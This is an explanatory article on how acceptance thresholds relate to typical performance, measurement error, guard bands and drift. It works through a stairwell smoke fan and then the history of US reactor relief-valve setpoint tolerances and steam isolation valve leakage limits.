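# Margins between design performance and acceptance thresholds in safety-critical equipment and AI evaluations

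## How a pass threshold turns ordinary units into failures

An acceptance test measures a unit and passes or fails it by comparing the result with a fixed value. Nuclear plants test valves this way, aircraft makers test wings, and armies test helmets. AI developers do the same when they score a model on a set of hazardous tasks and compare the score with a cut-off. There is no natural place to set the value, so somebody has to choose it, and that choice largely determines how many sound units fail and how many poor ones pass.

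When a pass threshold is close to the normal performance of sound units, some of them will fail because of ordinary variation. With a threshold far from that level, units can deteriorate considerably and still pass. Simple arithmetic for a hypothetical fan that pulls smoke out of a stairwell during a fire shows both effects.

### Four values on one scale

The fan's performance is measured as airflow in litres per second (L/s). The designer aimed for 1,050 L/s, which is the *design target*. Fans from the factory average slightly less, at 1,000 L/s with a standard deviation of 20 L/s, because the ducts reduce airflow more than the designer allowed for. That average and spread are the *typical performance*, which is what normally made, normally working units achieve. The building inspector passes a fan that measures 960 L/s or more, so 960 L/s is the *acceptance threshold*, the measured value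 at which the test changes from pass to fail. The fire analysis predicts that smoke will reach the stairs if airflow drops below 800 L/s, so 800 L/s is the *safety limit*, the value beyond which analysis predicts harm or loss of function.

A *margin* is the distance between two of these values, and it is ambiguous unless the speaker names both. This fan has a margin of 40 L/s (4% of its flow) between average performance and the acceptance threshold, and a margin of 200 L/s (20%) between average performance and the safety limit.

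A fan that measures 955 L/s fails its test but would still clear the smoke with plenty of capacity to spare. A result like this, slightly beyond the threshold, is a *near miss*. A fan with a snapped belt that moves 300 L/s is a *gross failure*, meaning that no reasonable change to the threshold would let it pass. If the log records only "fail", readers can't tell which kind of failure occurred.

The fan has to exceed its threshold, while other quantities, such as its vibration, have to stay below theirs. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) edition of the guide JCGM 106, is the standard treatment of such tests and gives examples of both kinds. A drinks container must withstand a pressure of at least 490 kPa, and waste water must contain no more than 10 nanograms of mercury per litre. In AI, the second kind is called a *rule-out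 test*. It is meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and the model passes by staying below the threshold. The mathematics is the same for both kinds apart from a change of sign.

### From distance to failure rate

Suppose that the readings from many fans follow a normal distribution, the familiar symmetrical bell curve. The share of fans beyond any point then depends on a single number, the distance between that point and the average, counted in standard deviations:

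z = (average − threshold) / standard deviation

When units must stay below a threshold, the order of subtraction is reversed. For the fan, z = (1,000 − 960) / 20 = 2.

About 68.3% of a normal distribution lies within one standard deviation of the average, 95.5% within two and 99.7% within three. The rest is split equally between the two tails, and only one tail fails a one-sided threshold. If the average passes by one standard deviation, the failure rate is therefore half of 31.7%, or about 16%. It is 2.3% at two standard deviations and 0.13% at three. In general, the failure rate is Φ(−z), where z is the number of standard deviations between the average and the threshold, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

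So about one fan in 43 fails, even though it may have no defect. It was made on the same line and to the same drawing as the others, and its performance happened to fall in the low tail of the distribution.

The failure rate climbs steeply as the margin between average performance and the threshold shrinks. If the average drops by 20 L/s, a 2% loss that nobody in the stairwell would notice, the failure rate rises from 2.3% to 16%. A maintenance manager who saw this sevenfold increase would probably start looking for a broken part.

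Suppose a building can open only if all ten of its fans pass. If each fan fails independently with probability p, the set passes with probability (1 − p)^10 and fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^10.

| Distance from average to threshold | One fan fails | A set of ten fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 16% | 82% |
| 2 standard deviations | 2.3% | 21% |
| 3 standard deviations | 0.13% | 1.3% |

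A distance from the threshold that looks comfortable for one fan gives a building with ten fans a one-in-five chance of failure. For all ten to pass 99% of the time, each fan can fail no more than about once in a thousand times, which requires a distance of 3.09 standard deviations. The same calculation applies to one unit that must pass ten separate tests.

These figures assume that the fans fail independently of one another and that the curve has the right shape. If all ten fans come from a poor batch, or the inspector uses one badly adjusted meter on all of them, the fans tend to fail together. The set then fails less often than the table suggests, but with several failed fans at once. The shape of the curve matters most in the tails, where the failures are. OIML gives the example of a ball bearing whose unwanted sideways motion averages 1 micrometre with a standard deviation of 0.5, against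 a limit of 2. The limit is two standard deviations above the average, so a normal curve would put 2.3% of bearings over it. But the motion cannot fall below zero, and the lopsided curve that OIML fits instead puts 4.2% over. Far from the average, a calculated failure rate can be wrong by a large factor even when the average and spread are right.

### False rejection and false acceptance

The 20 L/s spread in the readings comes from both real differences between fans and meter error. Their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If true airflow has a standard deviation of 16 L/s and meter error has one of 12 L/s, the readings have a standard deviation of √(16² + 12²) = 20 L/s.

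Because a reading can differ from the true value, a test can make two kinds of error. *False rejection* is failing a unit that is good enough. Its probability is called the *producer's risk* because the maker usually bears the cost of rejecting a good unit. *False acceptance* is passing a unit that is not good enough, and its probability is the *consumer's risk*. Metrologists distinguish the *tolerance limit*, a requirement on the true value, from the acceptance threshold, which applies to the reading. Suppose for now that the inspector sets both at 960 L/s.

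Out of 10,000 fans, about 62 truly move less than 960 L/s, but the inspector rejects about 228. Of those, 187 are sound fans that the meter read too low, while 22 weak fans pass. Far more fans truly move just over 960 L/s than just under it, so measurement error has many more chances to fail a sound fan than to pass a weak one. Dobbert and Stern, in *A Pragmatic Method for Pass/Fail Conformance Reporting that Complies with ANSI/NCSL Z540.3* (2010), point out the same imbalance in instrument calibration: when the acceptance threshold equals the tolerance limit, false rejections outnumber false acceptances.

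The table gives the outcome of several changes, each made on its own to the original set-up.

| Change | Sound fans rejected, per 10,000 | Weak fans accepted, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (threshold 960, meter error 12, fan scatter 16) | 187 | 22 |
| Threshold raised to 980 | 1,526 | 1 or 2 |
| Threshold lowered to 940 | 6 | 54 |
| Meter error halved to 6 | 50 | 16 |
| Fan scatter cut to 12 | 90 | 2 |

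Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, sometimes by much more. Raising it by 20 L/s stops about 20 more weak fans but also rejects more than 1,300 additional good ones. A better meter or more consistent manufacturing reduces both kinds of error. OIML treats the decision as an economic one, weighing the cost of the improvement against the money saved by making fewer mistakes.

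An *operating characteristic curve* plots a unit's probability of passing against its true quality. For the fan, that probability is Φ((true flow − threshold) / meter error). A fan whose true flow is 936 L/s passes only 2.3% of the time. The pass rate rises to 50% at the threshold of 960 L/s, 84% at 972 and about 98% at 984. Changing the threshold shifts the curve sideways. A more accurate meter makes the curve steeper, and a perfect meter would make it a vertical step at 960. Tests that count failures in a sample, like those for combat helmets, also have such curves, but the formula is different.

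Whether a fan is good enough depends on which limit it is judged against. Of 10,000 fans, 62 are below the tolerance limit, but none is below the safety limit of 800 L/s, which is more than twelve standard deviations below the average. Practically every rejection in the table is therefore false if the standard is what a fire requires. People who argue over whether a threshold is too strict often disagree about which standard applies, and more careful measurement will not settle that.

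### Guard bands

The simplest rule sets the acceptance threshold at the tolerance limit itself. Metrologists call this simple acceptance, or shared risk. It is least reliable when a reading falls right at the limit. If the inspector knows nothing about the fan except the reading, a fan that reads 960 L/s is as likely to be below the requirement as above it, so a pass has a 50% chance of being wrong. UKAS, the UK's accreditation body, devotes an appendix of *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023) to the problems with rules that ignore measurement uncertainty.

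The usual remedy is a *guard band*, a strip on the safe side of the tolerance limit where the inspector does not accept a measured result. Laboratories commonly size it as a multiple of the expanded uncertainty U, which is twice the standard deviation of the measurement error and covers about 95% of errors. ILAC, the worldwide association of laboratory accreditors, sets out the options in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (ILAC-G8, 2019). With no guard band, an accepted item can have up to a 50% chance of being out of tolerance. A band of 0.83U, which ILAC attributes to the 2017 edition of the engineering standard ISO 14253-1, keeps that chance below 5%. A band of U keeps it below 2.5%, and 1.5U keeps it below 0.16%.

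For the fan's meter, U is 24 L/s, so a guard band of 0.83U is 20 L/s wide and raises the acceptance threshold from 960 to 980 L/s. This is the case in the second row of the table above, where 1,526 sound fans are rejected. The band gives the consumer the intended protection, but it rejects this many sound fans because it leaves only one standard deviation between average performance and the threshold. If the factory's average had been 1,060 L/s, the same band would have rejected almost none.

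Even in favourable worked examples, guard bands cause a noticeable number of good units to be rejected. OIML describes a maker of precision resistors whose machine turns out 90 good units in every 100. With a narrow guard band of a quarter of U at each end of the permitted range, the inspection rejects nine of the ten bad units but also seven of the 90 good ones. *Evaluation of Guardbanding Methods for Calibration and Product Acceptance* (Delker, 2021), a study for the US nuclear weapons laboratories, calculates how false rejections increase as measurement gets worse. It expresses measurement quality as the ratio of the permitted deviation to the 95% uncertainty. Under the method Delker's laboratory prefers, and with 5% of units out of tolerance, false rejections are 2% when that ratio is 4 and 18% when it is 1.5. Subtracting the whole 95% uncertainty from the limit can push false rejections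 to 50% at a ratio of 1.5, because the guard bands then take up two-thirds of the permitted range.

Some standards, the best known being the American calibration standard ANSI/NCSL Z540.3, fix the risk and let the laboratory set the width of the band. Under the clause quoted by the instrument maker Fluke Calibration, the probability of incorrect acceptance decisions "shall not exceed 2%". This limit can be read as an average over a whole population of instruments or as a figure for the individual instrument being tested. Dobbert and Stern regard either reading as workable but note that the resulting thresholds can differ considerably. According to ILAC, an instrument can pass under a 2% average criterion even when its own chance of being out of tolerance is close to 50%.

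The fan's average rate of false acceptance is about 0.2% with no guard band, well inside the 2% rule, but the risk is much higher for a fan that reads exactly 960 L/s. An inspector who has never seen the model before can say only that such a fan is as likely to be below 960 as above it. An inspector who knows that these fans cluster around 1,000 can take a weighted average of the typical flow and the meter reading. The best estimate of the true flow is then about 974 L/s, and the chance that it is below 960 is roughly 7%. Knowing the typical performance helps a great deal near a threshold, but only if the fan belongs to the usual population, which a fan with a worn bearing does not.

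Guard bands can also lie on the other side of the limit, when wrongly failing something is the worse mistake. OIML gives the example of a police radar with an uncertainty of 2% and a speed limit of 100 km/h. An officer who wants to be 99.9% sure that the driver was speeding should write a ticket only if the radar reads about 107 km/h or more.

### Drift between tests

The calculations so far describe the fan on the day of its test. Afterward, the belt slackens and dust collects on the blades. This change in a unit's performance between tests is called *drift*, and the usual statement of measurement uncertainty leaves it out. According to an annex on conformance testing in a NASA handbook, calibration results ordinarily don't account for drift, transport and handling, or the surrounding conditions, and these effects can exceed the uncertainty or tolerance on the certificate.

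Technicians who maintain such equipment record two numbers at each visit. The *as-found* value is the measurement before any adjustment, and the *as-left* value is the measurement after adjustment, when the unit returns to service. Suppose that the fans' as-left readings average 1,000 L/s with a standard deviation of 20, as when new, and that the fans then lose an average of 24 L/s over the following year, with a standard deviation of 10. A year later, the as-found average is 976. The standard deviation of the readings has grown to √(20² + 10²), or about 22, and the distance from the average to the threshold has shrunk from 2 standard deviations to 0.7. About 24% of the fans now fail, up from 2.3%, and a set of ten has a 93% chance of containing at least one failure. The fans are ageing as their maker expected, but the acceptance threshold is too close to the as-new average to allow for a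 year of ageing.

Testing every six months would bring the as-found failure rate down to about 9%. Owners of measuring instruments often choose a target for the share of instruments still within tolerance at the end of the calibration interval, then lengthen or shorten the interval until the records match. NASA notes that when a sound instrument is wrongly failed at calibration, the failure enters its service history and can shorten the interval unnecessarily, because interval calculations respond more strongly to failures than to passes. The instrument is then tested more often, which costs more.

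Drift also explains why an inspector would not put the acceptance threshold right beside the safety limit. The weakest fan that still passes has a reading of exactly 960 L/s. The meter might have read 24 too high, so the true flow could be 936. In a bad year the fan might lose the average 24 plus another 20, which would leave 892 L/s, still well above the 800 at which smoke reaches the stairs. Adding up the bad cases like this is cruder than what reactor engineers do for trip settings, but it is good enough for a fan. With the threshold at 820 L/s, the same sum gives 752, and the fan might fall below the safety limit months before anyone tested it again. Hardly any sound fan would fail at 820, but a fan could lose a sixth of its airflow and still pass, and a maintenance crew that looked only at the pass and fail column would have no reason to open it up.

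## Reactor relief valves and the 1 percent tolerance

A boiling water reactor makes steam in the reactor vessel and sends it through pipes to a turbine. If a valve in those pipes suddenly shuts while the reactor is at power, pressure in the vessel climbs within seconds. Safety/relief valves on the pipes then open and discharge steam into a pool of water until the pressure falls. A relief valve's *setpoint* is the pressure at which it is supposed to open, and its *lift pressure* is the pressure at which it actually opens.

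US plants originally had to show that each valve opened within 1% of its setpoint. Valves often failed this test after a year or two in service. Some had only drifted slightly through ordinary ageing, but others had a fault that made them open late, and widening the limit was less clearly the right fix for those.

### Why a failed test counts against the past

A plant has between 5 and 20 of these valves, according to *Target Rock Safety Relief Valve Setpoint Drift Issue* (Erlanger, 2019), a memorandum by a division director at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The vessel's design pressure is 1,250 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure). The construction code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) requires the lowest setpoint to be no higher than this, and the valves to keep the peak pressure within 110% of the design pressure, or 1,375 psig.

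Many of these valves have a small pilot valve that senses the pressure and triggers the main valve. During a refuelling outage, the crew removes the pilot valves, fits new or refurbished ones, and sends the old ones to an outside laboratory. The laboratory measures the pressure at which each one first opens, its as-found value. The results usually come back after the reactor has restarted.

By then a failed valve is on a test bench and the plant is running on a different set. The failure still counts against the operating cycle that has just ended, because a plant's *technical specifications* (the operating rules attached to its licence) require the valves to be within limits whenever the reactor is running. Nobody can tell when a valve drifted out of tolerance, which may have been early in the cycle. The standard rules allow 14 days to restore a faulty valve. If a valve was probably out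 of tolerance for longer than that, the plant has broken its rules without knowing it, and the owner must send the NRC an event report. Most plants are allowed one valve beyond the limit. If two or more are beyond it, the whole relief system usually counts as having been inoperable.

### Where the 1% came from

The 1% figure began as a manufacturing standard for valves. Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant's *Safety/Relief Valves Safety Function Lift Setpoint Tolerance Relaxation* (1996) traces the plant's limit to specifications from the reactor's designer, General Electric (GE). Those specifications generally followed industry practice and the ASME construction rules of the time, although Browns Ferry itself was not built to those rules. The owner of Susquehanna, a two-reactor plant in Pennsylvania, gave a similar history when it applied to change its limits. The valves had a 1% design tolerance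 for construction, and the original test requirements followed from it. The NRC's approval of the change, *Susquehanna Steam Electric Station, Units 1 and 2* (Vaidya, 2011), repeats this history.

A maker can reasonably promise to set a new valve within 1% of its setpoint. Applying the same limit to a valve removed from a reactor makes the as-found limit equal to the as-left limit and leaves no allowance for drift. A valve that entered service 0.9% above its setpoint could drift up by only another 0.1% before it failed the test.

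In Susquehanna's records of 295 tests, relief valves drifted by an average of −0.78% between one bench test and the next, with a standard deviation of 1.56%. If every valve had started exactly at its setpoint and the drift followed a normal curve, 44% would have ended up more than 1% low and 13% more than 1% high, so more than half of these ordinary valves would have failed a 1% limit.

Something similar happened at D.C. Cook in Michigan in June 1992. Cook is a pressurised water reactor, in which the reactor's water stays liquid and boils a separate supply of water in steam generators. Its main steam safety valves protect the steam generators, but they had the same 1% tolerance. Weber and Blind (1992) told the NRC in *Licensee Event Report* that ten of Unit 1's 20 valves were outside that tolerance, all on the high side.

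Most of these failures were small. Two valves exceeded their upper limits by only 2 psi, lifting at 1,078 psig against a limit of 1,076 and at 1,098 against 1,096. The worst lifted at 1,153 psig, 7.3% above its setpoint of 1,075. Six of the ten valves lifted within 3% of their setpoints, so a 3% tolerance would have cut the failures from ten to four.

The plant's staff took those four valves apart and found nothing to explain the high readings. The manufacturer's chief engineer came to the site, reviewed the test and repair procedures, and recommended no changes. Cook's two units had already reported seven similar events since 1986.

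Weber and Blind concluded that the drift had not affected safety. In the most demanding event, the steam generators needed 8,000 cubic feet of steam relief per second, and the 16 valves that had opened within 3% could have supplied 10,304, without counting the four late valves. The plant decided to ask for a 3% tolerance.

Cook was not unusual. NRC staff concluded in 1992 that most of the safety and relief valves on reactor and main steam systems missed the 1% tolerance and that many were more than 3% high, according to *Issue 165*, the agency's review of relief-valve reliability.

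### The move to 3%

The owners' group for boiling water reactors had already submitted a GE report, NEDC-31753P, in February 1990 to support widening the tolerance from 1% to 3%. The NRC accepted it in March 1993 on condition that each plant supplied its own analyses. A plant had to show that the vessel would stay within its pressure limits and that the emergency pumps, the containment and the pipes that carry steam away from the valves could cope with valves that opened later.

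In Browns Ferry's report, engineers assumed that the steam lines shut while the reactor was at slightly more than full power, that the first automatic shutdown signal failed, and that one of the 13 relief valves didn't work. With the other valves opening 3% above their set pressure, they predicted that pressure in the vessel would peak at 1,257 psig, 118 psi below the code limit of 1,375.

The emergency pumps needed a separate check because they have to push water into the vessel against the pressure inside it. The lowest valve setpoint at Browns Ferry was 1,105 psig, so with a 3% tolerance the pumps might have to work against 1,138 psig, above their design requirement of 1,120 psig. The main emergency pump's turbine would have to run at 4,032 revolutions per minute instead of 4,000, still well below the 5,000 at which it trips.

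Browns Ferry Nuclear Plant kept the 1% tolerance for valves going back into service. A valve could now leave the workshop up to 1% high and drift by another 2% before it failed. The plant expected fewer event reports and less testing. Under the test code expected to take effect, each failure would mean testing two more valves, and if either of those failed, all the rest. The plant had been replacing all 13 valves at every outage, partly so that a failed test couldn't delay the restart.

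### Relaxing one side only

A valve that opens late lets pressure in the vessel rise further than the analysis allows. One that opens early may release steam when nothing is wrong, or begin to leak because the normal operating pressure is too close to the pressure at which it lifts. In its review of relief valves generally, the NRC lists opening below the setpoint as one way to start a loss-of-coolant accident.

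Susquehanna's valves, a spring-loaded type made by Crosby, tended to drift low. Of the 295 test results on record, 22 were below −3%, including three below −5%. The manufacturer had no explanation beyond normal variation. In November 2011 the NRC let the plant move its lower as-found limit from −3% to −5%. The upper limit stayed at +3% and the as-left tolerance at 1%.

Based on the plant's record, this change would have reduced low-side failures from 7.5% of tests to 1%. The method used for the fan gives nearly the same result. The average drift of −0.78% is 1.4 standard deviations from a limit of −3% and 2.7 from a limit of −5%, so a normal curve predicts 23 failures with the −3% limit and one with the −5% limit. The prediction is very accurate near the middle of the distribution but too low by two valves in the tail.

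The NRC reviewed whether valves opening at too low a pressure could cause harm. The lowest setpoint at Susquehanna was 1,175 psig, so a valve 5% low would open at about 1,117 psig. The reactor normally runs at 1,050 psig, which leaves 67 psi between operating pressure and the lowest permitted opening pressure. Two of the valves also had a powered opening mode set at 1,106 psig, so in a pressure surge they would open before any spring-operated valve, even one at the bottom of the new range. The manufacturer considered its valves able to work normally at up to 9% below setpoint.

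The staff worried that a looser limit would lead to less maintenance, and so to more drift and leakage. A leaking valve raises the risk of a damaging surge of water in the pipes after a power failure. Vaidya reports that the staff accepted the change because technicians would still reset every valve to within 1% and operators could detect a leak from the temperature of the valve's discharge pipe.

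None of this required a new overpressure analysis, because the existing ones assumed that the valves opened 3% high. Raising the upper limit to +5% would have required redoing them. The upper and lower limits of a tolerance can protect against different accidents even when they are the same size, so they need not change together.

### The 2019 memorandum

Susquehanna's solution could not help the plants with the most failures. Those plants used two-stage valves made by Target Rock, whose setpoints drift upward, the direction that matters for overpressure.

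Target Rock's three-stage valves of the early 1970s had sometimes opened when they shouldn't and then failed to close, so from 1978 several plants fitted a two-stage version. Tests soon showed that some of these were opening late. GE investigated and reported two causes in 1983: the stem of the pilot valve could bind in its guide, or corrosion could make the pilot's disc stick to its seat. GE thought binding was the main problem and recommended a new maintenance procedure. Further tests showed that sticking was more common than GE had believed. A valve with a binding stem usually opens within 5% of its setpoint, whereas a stuck disc has often raised the lift pressure by more than 10%.

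The NRC closed its review of the problem in 1999. It found plenty of margin between the pressures it expected and the vessel's limits, and it assumed that the technical specifications would require owners to keep improving the valves. Twenty years later, Erlanger found that valves at several plants were still failing large numbers of tests. NRC staff had reviewed event reports from 2007 to 2017 and listed ten units with recurrent drift. The trend had continued into 2019.

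| Unit | Relief valves | Rounds of tests with a reported failure | Share of valves failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browns Ferry 1 | 13 | 4 of 5 | 27.7% |
| Browns Ferry 2 | 13 | 3 of 6 | 19.2% |
| Browns Ferry 3 | 13 | 4 of 5 | 30.8% |
| Brunswick 1 | 11 | 2 of 5 | 7.2% |
| Brunswick 2 | 11 | 4 of 6 | 21.2% |
| Cooper | 8 | 6 of 7 | 21.4% |
| FitzPatrick | 11 | 5 of 6 | 53.0% |
| Hatch 1 | 11 | 5 of 5 | 41.8% |
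| Hatch 2 | 11 | 6 of 7 | 32.5% |
| Hope Creek | 14 | 6 of 6 | 51.2% |

The share of valves that failed at these units averaged 31%. The staff left out plants with few failures, so this is not an average for all US boiling water reactors. The Hatch figures also include some three-stage valves, and the staff counted a round as passed whenever they found no event report.

Drift was typically between 3% and 10%, compared with a usual limit of 3%, and the worst valve was 18.5% high. With a setpoint of 1,100 psig, that valve would have opened at about 1,304 psig, which is above the vessel's design pressure. Every failed two-stage valve had drifted upward, but no unit had all its valves fail in the same round of tests.

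If each of 11 valves failed independently 31% of the time, a plant would pass, with no more than one failure, in only about one round in ten. The ten units did better, passing 16 of 58 rounds, because failures were concentrated in particular plants and cycles.

By 2019 the industry was confident that the cause was corrosion, which forms an oxide that bonds the pilot disc to its seat. The steam has to break that bond before the valve can open, and later lifts are then within tolerance. The fault is difficult to study because the test that reveals the bond also destroys it. The owners' group considered taking some valves apart to examine them instead of testing them, but a dismantled valve can't give a valid test result, so they would have needed the NRC's permission.

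Owners had tried coating the discs with platinum, making them from a different alloy, and improving the insulation around the valves, but none of these repairs worked consistently. The owners' group was testing thicker platinum coatings in an autoclave, a pressure chamber that imitates a full reactor cycle, with mixed results. Other plants went back to a redesigned three-stage valve, which suffers less from bonding. But testing damaged some of those valves internally, and some valves failed to open on demand or to close again. Target Rock developed another design change to prevent the damage. A valve that opens at 8% above its set pressure may be safer than a three-stage valve that could fail to open or close.

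#### Why the NRC ordered no shutdown

Erlanger's memorandum concluded that the plants could keep running. Owners had recalculated the peak pressure using the lift values they measured, and in every event report the reactor system stayed within ASME's Service Level C limit. For a typical reactor of this kind, the worst overpressure event is a closure of the steam lines in which the reactor also fails to shut itself down. If every valve opens on time, pressure peaks at around 1,300 psig, below the Level C limit of 1,500 psig.

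Late opening should also do little harm to the fuel. The automatic shutdown normally comes almost at once, so the fuel is closest to overheating before the relief valves are due to open. Emergency pumps would have to work against higher pressure for a few seconds at most, during a period when the safety analyses generally do not rely on them.

The staff then estimated the effect on the risk of core damage. They first assumed that every relief valve would fail to open when the reactor didn't shut down, which is far worse than opening late. The resulting increase in core damage frequency counted as "small" on the NRC's scale. When they instead assumed that the valves' normal failure probability rose a hundredfold, the increase in core damage frequency was "very small."

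This is good evidence against an emergency shutdown, but it does not show that the drift was harmless. Level C allows large local deformations that may need inspection or repair, so the staff measured the margin from a limit some way beyond normal service. They also relied partly on the owners' own analyses in more than 100 event reports since 1999. They did not rate the issue as having very low safety significance, saying they had not done the extra work required.

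The legal problem remained that, after so many failures, it was hard to claim a reasonable expectation that the installed valves would meet their limits. The memorandum concluded that either the valves had to perform better or the requirement had to change. It considered orders, formal letters and a temporary waiver of enforcement, for which two refuelling cycles seemed reasonable. It recommended supporting the owners' group, which was working on both better coatings and a new requirement.

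### Judging the valves as a system

The new requirement became a proposal called TSTF-576, after the Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF), an industry group that drafts changes to the standard rules. The owners had hoped to submit it in the summer of 2019, but *Summary of February 1, 2022, Meeting with the Technical Specifications Task Force* (Honcharik, 2022) describes a workshop where participants were still looking for a way to proceed. In feedback on a later draft, the NRC (2023) counted more than 40 event reports in ten years and noted that the owners' evaluations had consistently found that the reactor was still protected against overpressure.

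The proposal relies on all the valves relieving the same vessel. Overpressure depends on how much steam they release together and when, so one late valve may make no difference if the others open on time. In an early version, a plant would put its as-found results back into the pressure analysis, and TSTF worked through invented examples of this. The example plant has 11 valves and a safety limit of 1,325 psig. Its original analysis assumes that ten valves open slightly late and one never opens, and predicts a peak of 1,270 psig.

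Suppose two valves lifted beyond the ordinary tolerance. Under the old rule, this is a failure. Rerunning the analysis gives 1,250 psig, so the system passes. This pressure is lower than the original prediction because two late valves relieve more steam than one late valve and one that stays shut.

In another example, nine of the 11 valves open late. The recalculated peak for the cycle just ended is 1,318 psig, 7 psi below the limit. The same drift in the current cycle, with a different load of fuel, would produce 1,340 psig and exceed the limit, and the plant might have to shut down. This finding is more useful than an event report about valves that have already been removed from the reactor.

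Revision 3, from September 2023, used a simpler method. A plant would set as-found limits for its valves as a group, for example by requiring ten valves to open within 3% of their setpoints and allowing one to open within 4%. Those limits would move from the technical specifications to the *core operating limits report*, which a plant can revise without first applying for a licence amendment. Technicians would still have to leave every valve within 1% of its setpoint.

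### The objection over discharge pipes

In March 2024 Robert Beaton, a senior nuclear engineer who had worked on the NRC's review, formally objected to the agency's draft approval. The NRC's *Non-Concurrence Process* file contains his argument and the reply. He accepted that a system limit could protect the vessel, but he was concerned about the pipe that carries steam away from each valve, because a valve that opens at higher pressure puts a greater load on its own pipe, whatever the other valves do.

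Hope Creek in New Jersey had calculated limits for both the vessel and the pipes when it moved its tolerance from 1% to 3%. The vessel would stay within its safety limit if 13 of the 14 valves opened at 1,250 psig, 11 to 13% above their setpoints. One pipe could tolerate a valve opening 39.4% high, but another could tolerate only 3%, and five of the 14 had limits below 11%. A rule that lets any one valve open within 4% of its setpoint would pass a valve that opened 3.5% high on the weakest pipe, exceeding that pipe's limit.

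At this plant, more than half of the valve tests had failed, and ten of the 14 valves failed in each of two rounds. The 2019 memorandum had expressed less concern about pipes. It cited a facility where loads stayed within Service Level D with drift of up to 20%, but Level D allows gross deformation and damage that needs repair.

Beaton also objected to the loss of prior review. He compared two changes to a valve with a setpoint of 1,100 psig and a tolerance of 3%. If the owner raises the setpoint to 1,121 psig and keeps the tolerance, it must assume in its analysis that the valve opens at 1,155 psig. It must assume the same pressure if it keeps the setpoint and widens the tolerance to 5%. The calculations are the same, but the owner would need a licence amendment for the first change. Under TSTF-576, it could make the second without sending the NRC its calculations. The proposal also required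 an NRC-approved method only for the overpressure analysis, not for the pipe loads.

Scott Krepel, the branch chief who wrote the agency's reply, said the valve requirement exists only to prevent overpressure, as the explanatory text of the standard rules states. The 1993 approval had required pipe analyses, but he did not think a past practice amounted to a policy. Most other effects of late opening, such as those on the emergency pumps, fall under separate technical specifications, though he acknowledged that the effects on the pipes do not. Owners would remain responsible for the pipes under the NRC's general rule on plant changes, which requires prior approval only when a change meets certain criteria. The agency already relied on that rule for other passive parts, including the grids that hold fuel rods in place, and its inspectors could check how plants set their limits.

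Krepel did not consider Beaton's two cases equivalent, because a plant that widened its as-found tolerance would still reset its valves to within 1% and would have to track their drift. That affects how the plant maintains its valves, but not the load on a pipe when a valve opens at 1,155 psig. Beaton was right that the old limit on each valve had protected the pipes as well as the vessel, whatever its official purpose. A group limit suits a pressure that all the valves share, but each pipe needs its own limit, and under the proposal the plant's owner would be responsible for making sure it had one.

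On 3 April 2024 Krepel recommended that the NRC issue its safety evaluation as written, and a deputy division director approved his reply. Beaton maintained his objection. The evaluation was still a draft, and any plant that wanted to use the new limits would also need its own licence amendment.

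## Reactor steam isolation valves and the leakage limit

Each main steam line of a boiling water reactor has two isolation valves in series, one inside the containment (the sealed structure around the reactor) and one outside it. The valves stay open while the reactor runs and shut if a steam pipe breaks outside the containment or if the core overheats and releases radioactive material. A typical reactor has four steam lines, each 18 to 28 inches in diameter, and so eight isolation valves.

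At each refuelling outage, the crew closes the valves, applies air or nitrogen at about 25 psi and measures the leakage. The usual limit is 11.5 standard cubic feet per hour (scfh) for each valve, or about 5.4 litres a minute. Around 1980, roughly four tests in ten failed. In the worst quarter of isolation-valve tests, the average leak was more than a hundred times the limit, whereas relief valves usually miss their setpoints by a few per cent.

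### Where 11.5 came from

*Value-Impact Analysis of Regulatory Options for Resolution of Generic Issue C-8* (Jamison, Vo and Tabatabai, 1990) traces the limit to a cautious estimate of the radiation dose to people near the plant. Engineers assume a severe accident that fills the containment with radioactive gas and particles. They estimate how much passes through the valves, how much settles or decays on the way out, and what dose people outside would receive. That dose must stay within the NRC's guidelines for reactor sites.

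If all four steam lines leak 11.5 standard cubic feet per hour (scfh) each, the total is 46 scfh. Graves (1990), in *Regulatory Analysis for the Resolution of Generic Issue C-8*, equates this with losing 0.27% of the containment's volume a day, compared with the limit of about 1% a day that a plant's rules typically set for the whole building.

For most early plants, a leak of 11.5 scfh per valve met the dose guidelines only if about 90% of the radioactive iodine stuck to surfaces before it got out. The engineers assumed the iodine would stick inside the steam pipes, the turbine and the condenser, a large vessel where steam turns back into water. Graves describes this calculation but doesn't show why it gives 11.5 rather than 10 or 15.

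As reports of leaking valves accumulated in the 1970s, NRC staff decided to stop relying on the turbine and condenser, which had not been designed to survive a severe earthquake. Plants with construction permits issued after 1 March 1970 had to install a *leakage control system*, and seventeen did. Most of these systems used blowers to draw leaked gas out of the steam lines and through filters.

The system had two weaknesses. It typically shut itself off if a valve leaked more than about 100 scfh, so it was unavailable for the worst leaks. And if the condenser survived the accident, running the blowers could increase the dose, because they released gas that would otherwise have stayed in the pipes and decayed.

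### The survey of 1979 to 1981

The NRC reviewed three years of leak tests and reported in *Information Notice No. 82-23* (July 1982) that 19 of the 25 operating boiling water reactors had at least one failed test. Graves and Jamison et al. both give 18 of 25 for the same survey, without explaining the difference. There were more than 151 failures, involving valves from all three manufacturers. The largest measured leak was 3,427 scfh, about 300 times the limit.

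From these data, NRC staff estimated that 58% of tests passed, 17% showed leaks between 11.5 and 100 scfh, and 25% showed leaks above 100 scfh. Leaks in that last group averaged about 1,500 scfh, according to *Item C-8*, the NRC's history of the problem.

If the NRC had responded by raising the limit to 100 scfh, almost nine times the old value, the pass rate would have risen only from 58% to 75%. The tests that still failed would have had leaks averaging 15 times the new limit. Some of the original failures were near misses, with leaks between 11.5 and 100 scfh, but most were far over the old limit.

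The 57 near misses listed in the notice were spread over twelve stations, but the 66 measured leaks above 100 scfh all came from five. One manufacturer's valve type accounted for most of the extreme leaks. When a limit is too close to typical performance, many plants are likely to fail it by small amounts. Large failures at a few plants suggest a problem with the valves or with how those plants maintain them.

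Four other owners together had more than 24 failures but did not measure or report leak sizes, so nobody could sort those failures into near misses and gross failures. The NRC estimated that gross failures make up 60% of all failures, but they make up 54% of those with a measured leak rate. The missing readings may explain the difference.

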